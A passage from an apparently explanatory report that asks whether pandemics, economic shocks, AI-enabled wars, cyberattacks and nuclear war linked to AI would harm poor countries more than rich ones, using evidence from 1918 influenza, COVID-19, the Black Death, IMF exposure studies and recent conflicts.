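This ratio is less certain than the historical finding behind it. According to CIDRAP's *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million*, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson pointed out that the assumed link with income puts mortality in the developed world at a third of its 1918 level, which he called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". If we triple the deaths in rich countries to undo this, the developing world's share of deaths falls only to 89 percent, but the gap in individual risk narrows from nearly five times to 1.6 times. The poor still do worse, but how much worse depends heavily on how well modern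 medicine would protect the rich.

The data probably understate how hard the 1918 pandemic hit poor countries. Few countries in Africa, the Middle East or Southeast Asia kept good death registers at the time, and many of those that didn't may have had higher death rates than the countries that did.

### COVID-19 and the protection of youth

COVID-19 looked at first like a counterexample, because it was far more dangerous to the old than to the young, and poor countries have young populations. *Estimating the COVID-19 infection fatality ratio accounting for seroreversion using statistical modelling* suggests that if people of the same age faced the same risk everywhere, about 0.24 percent of infections would be fatal in an average low-income country and 1.1 percent in a high-income one. Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020), in *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, also accounted for sex and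 existing illnesses, and predicted rates from 0.11 percent in Western Sub-Saharan Africa to 1.07 percent in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific.

Ghisolfi and colleagues warned that their figures for poorer regions were lower bounds, because they were based on data from countries with advanced hospitals. *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that the risk was higher in developing countries. It used 62 studies from 25 of these countries to compare deaths with infections, which it estimated from antibody surveys of random samples of the general population. An infected 20-year-old in these countries was 2.7 times as likely to die as one in a high-income country, and an infected 60-year-old was twice as likely. By the age of 80 the difference was small.

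Older people in developing countries were also about as likely to catch the virus as younger adults, whereas in rich countries many of them avoided it. It is hard to isolate a grandmother who shares a room with five relatives. This roughly cancelled out the advantage of having younger populations, so the typical fatality rate for a whole population was about 0.5 percent, close to that of high-income countries.

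A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the overall rates can match even when poorer people face twice the danger that richer people of the same age do.

| | Younger, poorer country | Older, richer country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of infections among people over 60 | 5% | 15% |
| Fatality under 60 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Fatality over 60 | 6% | 3% |
| Fatality overall | 0.49% | 0.54% |

Whether COVID-19 hit the poor hardest therefore depends on the comparison. The overall chance of dying once infected was similar across countries, but a 40-year-old in a developing country was in much more danger than a 40-year-old in a developed one. More of the dead in poorer countries were also young or middle-aged, so they lost more years of life. That matters a great deal if we judge how badly off people are by their whole lives.

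The evidence has weaknesses, most of them due to poor records. In Zambia, only one in ten people who died with COVID-19 symptoms and tested positive afterwards appeared in the national registry as a COVID-19 death. In countries with poor death certification, Levin and colleagues found a typical fatality rate of 0.05 percent using official figures and 0.6 percent using estimates of excess deaths, a twelvefold correction that leaves a lot of room for error. Some places also had rates far below what the model predicted. In the Indian state of Karnataka, for example, the rates based on reported deaths were about a twentieth of the prediction. "Developing" here also includes middle-income countries such as Brazil, so the average may not describe the very poorest.

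Still, Brookings' *COVID-19 is a developing country pandemic*, which uses a separate set of excess-death estimates, similarly finds that mortality was at least as high in developing countries as in rich ones.

Wealth did not guarantee safety from COVID-19. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income*, found that infected people under 65 were more likely to die in New York City from March to May 2020 than in most of the other places they studied, which included Mexico, Brazil and several European populations. New York was one of the first large cities to face the virus and had little time to prepare. A disease that spreads quickly enough may reach the rich first and overwhelm even good hospitals.

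Within cities and countries, though, poorer groups usually did worse. In Mumbai, the share of people with COVID-19 antibodies was about four times as high in the slums as elsewhere. Gavi's *The stark reality of how COVID-19 has worsened global inequality* cites official data showing that Black people in the United States were twice as likely to die of the disease as white people.

Unequal access to vaccines then widened the gap. When Levin and colleagues wrote, fewer than 10 percent of people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most people in high-income countries had. If a vaccine prevents 90 percent of deaths among those who get it, a country that vaccinates 10 percent of its people at random avoids 9 percent of the deaths it would otherwise have from then on, and one that vaccinates 70 percent avoids 63 percent. If the two countries were otherwise identical, the first would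 have about two and a half times as many deaths over that period.

The economic damage from Covid-19 reached people who never caught the virus. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 70 million more people were in extreme poverty in 2020 than in 2019, the largest yearly rise since its count began in 1990.

### A pathogen made with AI's help

AI might contribute to a pandemic by helping someone find, alter or produce a dangerous virus. Public evidence that it could do so has grown but remains indirect. In a 2024 experiment by RAND, an American research institute, teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model, and expert judges found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. The models in that test are now far out of date. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored most of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions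 about practical laboratory problems. In May of that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

These results mostly concern knowledge and advice. Someone who wants to make a virus also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and no one has publicly shown that AI can guide a beginner through the whole process. No known outbreak has been traced to help from AI. It is reasonable to take the danger seriously, though its probability is unknown.

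If such a pathogen did spread, the record suggests that it would probably hit the poor hardest, and the gap between rich and poor might be wider than in the COVID-19 pandemic. In that pandemic, young populations offset worse care in developing countries only because the virus mostly spared the young. Worse care seems to have doubled an infected person's risk of dying from COVID-19 at age 60 and multiplied it by 2.7 at age 20. If it did the same for a disease that kills 1 percent of infected people of every age in rich countries, the disease would kill 2 to 2.7 percent of those infected in developing countries, and a low average age would not lower that figure.

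The deadlier a disease is, the less the death rates of infected rich and poor people can differ. If it kills half of those infected even with the best care, bad care can at most double the risk of death. If it kills 90 percent even with the best care, the poor can be at most 11 percent more likely to die once infected. Murray and colleagues called their estimate of 62 million deaths a plausible upper bound for a pandemic, but they were considering natural influenza, and someone designing a pathogen may aim for something worse. For the most extreme pathogens, the difference between rich and poor would depend on who could avoid infection.

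That depends partly on where the outbreak starts. An attacker might release the virus in a rich capital, and a remote village could have weeks or months of warning. But the antibody surveys from 2020 give little reason to think that the virus would take long to reach poor places, where many people cannot work from home or stock up on food. AI might also speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, but poor countries might get them later than everyone else, as happened with COVID-19 vaccines.

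### When disasters narrowed the gap

Some historical work seems to point the other way. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in economic inequality have nearly always followed mass violence or disaster. He names mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse and lethal plague as the main causes. His best-known example of a plague is the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352.

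People who survived the Black Death often ended up better off. In England, labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the following century, by most estimates. Institut Montaigne describes a new balance of high mortality and high incomes across Western Europe, and reports that inequality fell in every place with good records from just before and after the plague, most of which are Italian states.

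The usual explanation is that the plague killed people but left the land intact. Suppose output rises with the square root of the number of workers, and a third of them die. Total output falls by only 18 percent, so output per worker rises by 22 percent. Landowners have to compete for labour, so wages go up.

This is a gain for the survivors, but it doesn't show whether the catastrophe was good for the poor as a group. Suppose that every worker lived on $2 a day before the plague and $2.45 after it, and that well-being is proportional to the logarithm of income, with a life on $1 a day valued at zero. Each survivor's well-being rises by 29 percent. But a third of the workers are dead, and the total well-being of the original group, counting the dead as zero, falls by 14 percent. Wages alone would show an improvement because they are measured only among the survivors.

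The same problem affects statistics on poverty. Alfani (2022), in *Epidemics, Inequality, and Poverty in Preindustrial and Early Industrial Times*, argues that very deadly epidemics could reduce poverty either by redistribution towards the poor or by killing them. If an epidemic kills 30 of the 40 poor people in a town of 100, and nobody else, the poverty rate drops from 40 percent to 14 percent even though nobody has become richer.

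Even among survivors, epidemics seem to have rarely reduced inequality. Alfani's *Economic Inequality in Preindustrial Times* (2021) finds that inequality of income and wealth rose almost continuously nearly everywhere in Europe from about 1300 to 1800, except in the century after the Black Death. Plague kept returning during those centuries, and the outbreak of 1629–31 killed much of northern Italy's population, but inequality soon began rising again. Alfani and Murphy's *Plague and lethal epidemics in the preindustrial world* stresses that epidemics with similar numbers of victims could have very different consequences.

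Alfani thinks the difference lay mainly in the institutions in place when each epidemic struck, such as inheritance rules. If a landowner dies and the law divides his estate among many heirs, some of them will sell their small plots, and labourers with higher wages can buy them. By the seventeenth century, many rich Italian families had legal arrangements that kept their estates whole, so another plague did much less to break them up.

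Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many early states and empires took so much from their subjects in taxes, labour and military service that ordinary people could be healthier and freer after the state fell apart. Skeletons from after the fall of the western Roman Empire, for instance, are on average taller than those from before it, which suggests better nutrition. But migration can also change average height, and survivors could be taller even if a great many people died in the collapse.

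Kemp expects a modern collapse to do more harm than earlier ones did. A Roman peasant could feed herself without the empire, but most people today depend on distant suppliers for food, medicine or fuel, and relatively few know how to farm. Even a smallholder living on $3 a day may rely on imported fertiliser and a vaccination programme that foreign donors pay for.

The wage gains after the Black Death also depended on landowners needing workers they could not easily replace. If AI systems and robots could do most of the work by the time a catastrophe struck, employers would have much less reason to compete for the survivors.

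## Would an economic shock from AI hit poor countries hardest?

For now, AI directly threatens workers in poor countries less than workers in rich ones. Most of them farm, build, cook, carry or sell, and current AI does little of that work. If a sudden economic shock from AI did hit poor countries hardest, the harm would probably come indirectly, through lost customers, loans and aid, and it would last longer because their governments can do less about it. Most of the evidence compares countries by average income, which is a rough guide to whose present condition is worst and hides large differences within each country.

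### Fewer jobs within AI's reach

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the best-known estimate. It puts the share of jobs exposed to AI at about 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries.

"Exposure" here means the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities an occupation requires, which is narrower than its meaning in the hazard formula. An occupation counts as highly exposed if its overlap is above the median, which means only that AI is more relevant to it than to most other occupations. Cazzaniga and colleagues then give each occupation a second score for how much its social, ethical and physical setting protects workers from replacement. Judges and clerks both work with text, but few people would let software sentence a defendant unsupervised, so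 AI is likely to help the judge and may replace the clerk. Applying both scores to employment data from 142 countries gives these shares of all jobs.

| | AI likely to help | AI may replace | Little exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 60% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 74% |

Low-income countries have fewer jobs at risk from AI, but their exposed jobs are less likely to benefit from it. AI may replace 69 percent of the exposed jobs there, compared with 55 percent in advanced economies.

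Later studies mostly find the same ranking. A 2025 IMF paper raised the figure for emerging markets to 42 percent and left the other two unchanged, according to BOOM's *IMF Flags AI as a New Driver of Global Inequality*. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts far fewer jobs at risk of automation, 14.2 percent in high-income countries and 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income ones. This is mainly because it counts only the jobs with the highest exposure scores, whereas the IMF counts all jobs above the median. It also finds that AI could make workers more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7 percent in rich ones.

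That last finding is much more hopeful than the IMF's, but there is a reason to discount it. According to the International Labour Organization's summary of its joint paper with the World Bank, people whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, even in poor countries, while many of those whose work it could improve lack a reliable connection, so the losses may come before the gains.

The gap in exposure between rich and poor countries is probably wider than the scores indicate. One widely used index relies on descriptions of American jobs, but people with the same job title in a poorer country tend to do fewer tasks that suit AI, and many have no computer or internet access (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026, *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*). An accounts clerk who keeps a paper ledger is harder to replace with software than one who works in a spreadsheet.

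Hiring data also suggest that AI has so far affected high-income countries more. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of online job adverts in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, adverts for the jobs that AI can most easily do fell markedly in high-income countries. The fall elsewhere was much smaller and may have been due to chance. One likely reason is that few people in the poorest countries use AI. In April 2025, about 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries.

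### Who would lose their jobs?

The workers exposed to AI in a poor country are rarely its poorest people. They tend to live in cities and have studied past secondary school, and many work in offices. A woman who loses a clerical job in Nairobi may suffer badly, but she probably started well above the extreme poverty line.

These jobs matter out of proportion to their number. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. Office work has also given women and young people a way into secure employment. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) reports that 4.7 percent of women's jobs in one sample were highly exposed to automation, against 2.4 percent of men's. Losing such jobs would do particular harm in parts of the Middle East and North Africa, where more than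 a quarter of young people in some countries are already unemployed and educated young people have few other openings.

More than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves, so they cannot be laid off. But a street trader who sells lunches to clerks loses income when the clerks lose their jobs. The first people to lose work may be fairly well off by local standards, while the people who depend on their spending are much poorer.

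### How the shock would spread

Cazzaniga and colleagues say their method leaves out trade links and cross-border effects. We therefore cannot use their figures to predict what would happen to a country with few jobs exposed to AI if its main export markets fell into recession.

Two quite different events could start such a recession. AI might improve so quickly that companies in rich countries dismiss millions of office workers within a year or two. Or AI might disappoint investors, so that share prices collapse and companies stop building data centres. A call centre in Manila has most to fear from AI that works well, and a chip factory in Malaysia from AI that doesn't. (A slower danger is that smart robots will make cheap labour less of an advantage and close off growth through factory exports, but this would take years.)

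An economic shock from AI would reach poor countries most directly through lost service exports. The Philippines is among the countries most dependent on them. Its call centres and back offices earn about $38 billion a year, roughly 8 percent of GDP, and employ about 1.8 million people. India earns several times as much from software and office services, but its economy is much larger. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also tried to become regional centres for this work.

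The evidence on whether AI is already taking these jobs is mixed. The World Bank cites a 39 percent fall in 2025 in work outsourced to developing countries on a large freelance platform. But it also cites studies that find no effect, or even a rise in outsourcing because AI makes the workers more productive. In South Asia, monthly job listings have fallen by about 20 percent for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace, and multinational companies have cut back more than local ones.

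If the Philippines suddenly lost 39 percent of its earnings from these services, it would lose about $15 billion, or 3 percent of GDP. That would be a severe recession, but the loss would be below the 5 percent of GDP that Ireri and colleagues use as their threshold for critical harm. The industry would have to lose about three-fifths of its revenue to reach that threshold, not counting knock-on losses to shops and landlords. Most low-income countries sell too few of these services to suffer a loss that large relative to GDP.

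**Remittances.** Many more poor households depend on money from relatives abroad. Migrants sent home roughly $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than three times total foreign aid. India and Mexico receive the largest sums, but smaller economies depend more on remittances. In Honduras, for instance, they make up about a quarter of GDP, and most of that money comes from the United States. A 20 percent fall in remittances would cost Honduras about 5 percent of GDP.

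A fall that large is unlikely, judging by the past. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasters expected remittances to drop by about 20 percent in 2020, but remittances fell by less than 2 percent. Migrants cut their own spending first, and many received government support. Many work in construction, cleaning, farming and care, where AI has replaced few people. But a deep recession that stopped building work would hurt migrants in construction whether or not AI could do their jobs.

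Investors who lose money in New York often sell what they own in riskier countries to cover their losses. In March 2020, foreigners withdrew about $83 billion from shares and bonds in emerging markets, a record for a single month. The countries most at risk are those that attract this money in good times, such as Brazil, South Africa and Egypt, rather than the very poorest, which receive little of it.

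Capital flight does much of its damage through the exchange rate. Suppose a government owes $10 billion and its currency falls from 100 to the dollar to 125. In local currency, the debt rises from 1,000 billion to 1,250 billion, even though the government has borrowed nothing more. Imported fuel, medicine and fertiliser also become more expensive, which hurts even people who have never owned shares.

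**Debt.** At the same time, new loans become more expensive or impossible to get. Almost no government in sub-Saharan Africa could sell dollar bonds to international investors between the spring of 2022 and January 2024. Kenya borrowed at about 6.9 percent in 2014, but had to offer about 10.4 percent when it returned to the market in February 2024. On a $1.5 billion bond, that adds more than $50 million a year in interest. An AI crash might not raise rates this much, because central banks in rich countries would probably cut theirs, but lenders could still demand a larger premium from governments they consider risky.

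**Aid.** The poorest countries have little access to bond markets and depend more on aid. Donors gave about $212 billion in 2024. If a recession reduced donors' incomes by 5 percent and they kept giving the same share, aid would fall by about $11 billion. Political decisions can reduce aid by much more than that. Aid fell by about 7 percent in 2024, and several large donors then announced deeper cuts, though no recession had forced them to. Donor governments facing mass unemployment at home might cut aid before other spending, which would put countries such as Malawi and South Sudan at risk. Clinics that rely on donors for medicines would be affected within months.

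**Commodities.** In about two-thirds of developing countries, commodities such as oil, metals and crops bring in more than 60 percent of the earnings from goods exports. During the 2008 financial crisis, the price of oil fell from over $140 a barrel to under $40 in six months. A similar fall would badly hurt Angola and Nigeria, while Kenya and Ethiopia, which import their oil, would save money. Zambia depends on copper, which data centres use in large quantities, so it would gain from an AI boom and lose from a bust.

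If AI shares crashed, few of the investors who lost money would live in poor countries. The economist Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households about $20 trillion and foreign investors about $15 trillion. The more direct danger to developing countries is that AI companies would stop buying equipment. The World Bank expects five American technology companies to invest $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual economic output. Goods used to build AI systems made up nearly 17 percent of world trade by the end of 2025, and low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of them. The largest exporters among those countries are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand.

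Most of these channels affect middle-income countries first, because they have more exports, foreign investment and bond financing to lose. Aid is the main exception, and commodities and remittances can matter at any income level. A subsistence farmer in a remote part of Chad is therefore fairly safe from a stock market crash, unless she relies on a donor-funded clinic, money from a relative abroad or imported food.

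### Who could soften the blow?

If the same shock did reach a rich and a poor country, the rich one could do far more to protect its people. The table combines figures from the IMF and the International Labour Organization, which group countries by income slightly differently.

| | Rich countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF preparedness for AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
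| People with at least one social protection benefit | 86% | 71% (upper-middle), 32% (lower-middle) | 10% |
| Extra spending and tax relief during COVID-19, as a share of GDP | 12% | 6% | 3% |

The preparedness score, which uses data from 2023, is the least informative about a sudden shock. It combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, so it mainly measures whether a country can make good use of AI. A country with fast internet and many programmers would score well on some of these and might also have more jobs to lose. But the index also covers labour market policies, which would help people find new work.

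Social protection coverage is a better guide, though the figures overstate protection in some countries. A person counts as covered if she receives, or is entitled to, a single benefit, such as a child allowance or an old-age pension, neither of which would replace lost wages. Only about one in six unemployed people worldwide receives unemployment benefit. Governments struggle to identify informal workers who lose their jobs, because these workers have usually paid no contributions and have no employer to report the job loss. AI might help, but it hasn't done so reliably. In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone data was worse than traditional methods at finding poor households, according to the World Bank.

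The COVID-19 figures, which run to the autumn of 2021, show what governments did in a global emergency. Because they are shares of GDP, they understate the gap per person. Twelve percent of GDP is $6,000 per person in a country that produces $50,000 per person, while 3 percent is $30 in one that produces $1,000. Part of the gap reflects differences in need, since some poor countries had shorter lockdowns, but much of it reflects how much each government could borrow.

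Rich countries can also borrow in their own currencies, and their central banks can buy the bonds if nobody else will. A poor country that tries this risks inflation and a falling currency, which makes its dollar debts harder to repay. It may have to cut spending just as its people need more help. The IMF and other lenders can cover part of the shortfall, usually with conditions and often after a delay.

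### Kenya and the United Kingdom

Ireri and colleagues imagine Kenya and the UK each losing $200 billion, which is about 150 percent of a year's output for Kenya and 6 percent for the UK. No country can lose 150 percent of its income in one year, so the example only makes sense for Kenya if the loss includes destroyed property or continues for several years. An economic shock is also unlikely to cost both countries the same number of dollars. If the world lost $200 billion and each country's share were proportional to its output, Kenya would lose about $240 million, or 0.2 percent of its output.

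A fairer test would give each country a loss that reflects its exposure. Suppose that a third of the jobs at risk of automation disappear within a year, and that everyone who loses one loses all of an average wage. If we use the World Bank's averages for rich and developing countries, total pay falls by 4.7 percent in the UK and 1.5 percent in Kenya. (AI companies would receive some of the money that employers saved, but few of these companies are based in either country.)

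Whether Britons or Kenyans lose more well-being then depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. The average Briton's income buys about nine times as much as the average Kenyan's. If each country spread its loss evenly, the average Kenyan's loss of well-being would compare with the average Briton's as follows.

| Elasticity of marginal utility | Job losses only | If indirect losses double Kenya's total |
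|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 0.3 times | 0.6 times |
| 1.5 | 0.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 2.8 times | 5.6 times |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the value that Hallegatte and colleagues used for natural disasters, the direct losses harm Kenya and Britain almost equally. If Kenya also loses a modest amount of exports, remittances or aid, it is clearly harmed more. With logarithmic utility, Britain is still harmed more unless Kenya takes much longer to recover.

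Kenya would probably take longer to recover because of the limits on its borrowing and social protection. If its direct losses lasted four years and Britain's lasted one, Kenyans would lose more well-being in total, even on the logarithmic measure. The example also assumes that each country's loss is spread evenly, which would not happen in any country. Britain's benefits system would pass part of the cost to taxpayers, while a Kenyan who lost her job would mostly have to rely on her family. A loss does more harm when it falls on a few poor households than when many people share it.

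Poor countries could easily suffer most from an economic shock even if rich countries lose more money or a larger share of their income. How likely this is depends on the indirect losses and how quickly countries recover, and neither is well understood for AI.

### Which of these claims rest on data?

The best data are on governments' capacity to respond, because benefit coverage and COVID-19 spending show what governments did. These records are patchier in poor countries. Aid, remittances, trade and the effects of earlier crises are also measured, though imperfectly. But the pandemic and the 2008 crash had nothing to do with AI, so using them as a guide assumes that an AI shock would spread in a similar way.

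The online job adverts are direct evidence about AI, but they miss most work in countries where nearly nine in ten people work in firms with fewer than ten workers. The exposure figures combine employment data with judgements about which tasks AI can do. Cazzaniga and colleagues published their figures in January 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since.

Claims about a widening gap between countries rely more on models. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries, and that better preparation would probably not close the gap. Because they model unequal gains, a poor country could fall further behind without becoming poorer, so their estimate is weak evidence that poor countries would suffer in a crash. UNDP's warning that disruption will fall most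 heavily on the least prepared is also a prediction, and the hiring data so far suggest the opposite.

The Kenyan and British job losses are invented, and the World Bank's long-range figures are scenarios. In the most dramatic scenario, AI becomes able to do routine manual work, and a tenth of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year. By 2035, more than half of workers in low- and middle-income countries would be in exposed jobs, including many in farming and manufacturing.

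## Would AI-enabled war and infrastructure failure hit poor countries hardest?

Most wars happen in poor or middle-income countries, so if AI makes war deadlier, people there will probably suffer most of the extra harm. It is harder to say who would lose most from a large cyberattack or a nuclear war. Rich countries depend more on computers and industrial farming, and many are far enough north to lose most of their harvest if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Poor countries are less able to recover, and many import food that other countries might stop selling. As with economic shocks, most of the evidence concerns people's present condition and compares whole countries.

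### Where wars happen

Over the past 40 years, Africa, Asia and the Middle East have had the most armed conflicts involving a government, according to Abungu and colleagues. Africa alone had about 31 in 2020. In 2017 it also had more than 50 conflicts in which no government took part, such as fighting between militias.

Conflict tends to be more common in poorer countries, with exceptions. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that 421 million people in extreme poverty lived in countries suffering from conflict or instability, more than in all other countries combined. War makes countries poor, and poverty also makes war more likely, because a government with little money struggles to control its territory and a young man without work gives up little by joining a militia. But the war in Ukraine has killed far more people than most conflicts in poorer countries, a difference that a count of conflicts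 doesn't show.

Because of this gap, AI could do more harm in poor countries even if it raised the rate of war deaths by the same percentage everywhere. Suppose war kills 100 people per million each year in a poor region and five per million in a rich one. If AI raises both rates by 20 percent, 20 more people per million die each year in the poor region and one more in the rich region. The rich region's rate would have to rise to 25 per million, five times its old level, to match the poor region's increase.

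### Drones and AI in recent wars

Drones are now common in Africa's wars. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, report that Ethiopia used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones against rebels in Tigray and that Mali used them against separatists in Kidal. In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces use drones to attack each other and civilians.

Most of these weapons make little use of AI. Tombe and Kilungu describe the TB2 as semi-autonomous. It can fly a route and land by itself, but a person on the ground chooses the target and fires. Their one African example of a fully autonomous weapon is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone. Forces allied with Libya's UN-recognised government used it in 2020. The UN experts they cite reported that it could attack without a link to its operator, but did not establish that it had killed anyone without a human decision.

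The clearer reports of AI-assisted targeting concern well-funded armies. Abungu and colleagues cite reports that Israel's military has used an AI system called the Gospel to identify targets, and that it flew drone swarms in Gaza in 2021. The people under attack were much poorer than Israelis, so rich people won't necessarily suffer most just because rich armies own the most advanced weapons.

The war in Tigray, which began in 2020, killed several hundred thousand people by some estimates. A local war in a poor country can therefore become a catastrophe with very little help from AI. Hunger and the collapse of health care probably caused a large share of the deaths, which suggests that AI would do the most damage if it helped armies besiege a region or destroy its clinics, power and water supply, rather than just making weapons more accurate.

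### Could more capable AI make these wars worse?

Abungu and colleagues expect it to, for several reasons. A leader who can send machines into battle risks fewer soldiers' lives and less public anger, so starting a war becomes easier. Software that aims a weapon lets people with little training carry out attacks, and a small group could control a large number of drones. Machines can also keep operating in smoke or poisonous air, and people who can kill anonymously from a distance may do so more readily. Finally, an error by one automated system could set off a rapid series of attacks and counterattacks before anyone could stop it. (They also mention the danger that AI might help people make biological weapons.)

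These reasons don't all apply equally to poor countries. Public anger over dead soldiers restrains elected governments more than it restrains warlords, so the first reason may apply mainly to rich countries, though they often fight their wars in poorer ones. Software that replaces training matters more to a militia with many recruits but few skilled ones. Better aim could also spare civilians if the attacker wanted to, and better surveillance might help a government end a rebellion sooner.

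Abungu and colleagues argue that armed groups in poor countries can get advanced AI weapons from others, even though these groups might lack the expertise and computing power to use them. Foreign governments often arm one side in a civil war, and Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have faced accusations of supplying weapons and drones to the sides in Sudan's civil war. Armed groups can also convert commercial products or buy smuggled weapons, and prices tend to fall over time.

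The spread of drones supports this reply, since Ethiopia and Mali could use the TB2 without knowing how to build one. AI weapons will probably reach wars in poor countries in the same way. Abungu and colleagues do not forecast how many more people these weapons would kill.

### Do less digital countries lose less in a cyberattack?

A country that keeps its records on paper is less vulnerable to hackers, and older equipment can make recovery easier. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by going to substations and operating the switches by hand, which would have been harder on a fully automated grid.

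Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but only 2 percent of its data centres, according to Tombe and Kilungu. That leaves fewer local targets, but it also means African banks and ministries often rely on computers abroad, so an attack on a cloud company in Virginia could stop payments in Nairobi.

Countries that have moved their public services online without building strong defences may be hit hardest. In April 2022, the criminal group Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded a ransom. The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems. Traders had to return to paper forms and email while goods piled up, and the tax system stayed down until June. In May, the new president declared a national emergency. At the end of that month, a second attack hit the agency that runs the public hospitals. The agency switched off its digital patient records and postponed tens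 of thousands of appointments.

The attack on Costa Rica cost businesses an estimated $30 million a day. At that rate, losses would have taken nearly four months to reach 5 percent of the country's roughly $70 billion GDP, the threshold Ireri and colleagues use for critical harm. The attack was serious but probably not catastrophic by that standard. Costa Rica was much richer than most African countries, and it received help from the United States and Spain. A poorer country might have fewer services to lose in such an attack, but it might also have fewer people who could restore them.

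Wealth does not guarantee a quick recovery either. In May 2021, the ransomware group Conti attacked Ireland's public health service. Conti handed over the decryption key for free and Ireland could pay for outside specialists, but the service still needed about four months to restore nearly all its systems. Ireland could keep most hospitals open in the meantime.

A country that is less exposed to a cyberattack can still lose more from it if recovery is slow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack stops 80 percent of public services in a rich country for five days and 30 percent in a poor country for 20 days. The rich country loses the equivalent of four full days of services (0.8 × 5), and the poor country loses six (0.3 × 20). In this example, the poor country does worse if its recovery takes more than about 13 days.

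The link between AI and ordinary cyberattacks is better documented than the link between AI and deadlier wars in poor countries. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and that they broke into a few of them. This is the company's own account, and the campaign was meant to steal information, not to shut down services such as hospitals.

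AI can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses, but poor countries may be slow to benefit. If AI companies gave their best security tools first to governments and large firms in rich countries, attackers might obtain similar abilities from a stolen or openly published model before a ministry in Malawi had any way to respond. Shared software would offer some protection. If an American company uses AI to find and fix a flaw in its operating system, the ministry can install the same update, provided it uses a supported version and has someone to install it.

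### Can rich countries' defences justify a risky release?

Some people who work on AI policy think dangerous models will eventually become widely available whatever regulators do, so they want societies to become better at withstanding the harm. A position piece on an online forum accepts this but warns against using stronger defences in rich countries to justify releasing riskier models. Once a model is available worldwide, its misuse can harm people in countries without those defences.

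The author argues that most of the developing world will not catch up by 2030. Resilience to AI depends on engineers who can restore a hacked power grid, health systems that can contain an outbreak, and competent officials who can reach AI companies quickly in an emergency, all of which take a long time to develop. In one of the author's examples, a region tries to set up a digital bank, but its enemies use AI to rob the bank repeatedly until everyone goes back to cash.

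Possible shortcuts include copying simple protections, as most airports copied new security procedures after the attacks of September 11, 2001, reusing software developed elsewhere, and buying protection from foreign companies. The author doubts that copying would be enough against the worst attacks, and worries that buying protection would leave poor countries dependent on a few foreign companies or a great power.

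The author calls these beliefs tentative and admits that "the developing world" is too broad a category, since India could probably adapt in ways that the Democratic Republic of Congo could not. In some places, so few people may have technical skills that misuse is very unlikely, even though an attack would do great damage. The benefits of AI might also outweigh the risks in some cases.

If a company decides that a model is safe enough because American hospitals can withstand the attacks it makes possible, it has not shown that the model is safe enough for hospitals in Kinshasa. This does not mean that releasing the model would be bad for Kinshasa overall, because it might also help doctors there or help engineers protect the hospitals' computers. The overall effect depends largely on whether defences spread as easily as attacks do. Software updates sometimes might, but trained staff and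 working backup systems are much harder to export.

### How might AI lead to nuclear war?

The link from AI to nuclear war is more speculative. An AI system might mistake harmless signals for incoming missiles, or leaders relying on AI might make decisions too quickly to check whether a warning is real. If AI became good enough at tracking submarines, a country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and be tempted to strike first. A government might also attack a rival that seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

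AI could also reduce the risk of nuclear war by catching false alarms that people miss. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI changes the probability of nuclear war. Researchers can use models of the resulting famine to help identify who would suffer, but not to estimate how likely AI is to cause it.

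### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear explosions over cities could start huge fires that send soot high into the atmosphere. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight for years, lowering temperatures and reducing rainfall in some regions. In 2022, a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, published the best-known estimate of the famine that might follow. In the worst case, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, the famine would put 5 billion people on the brink of death.

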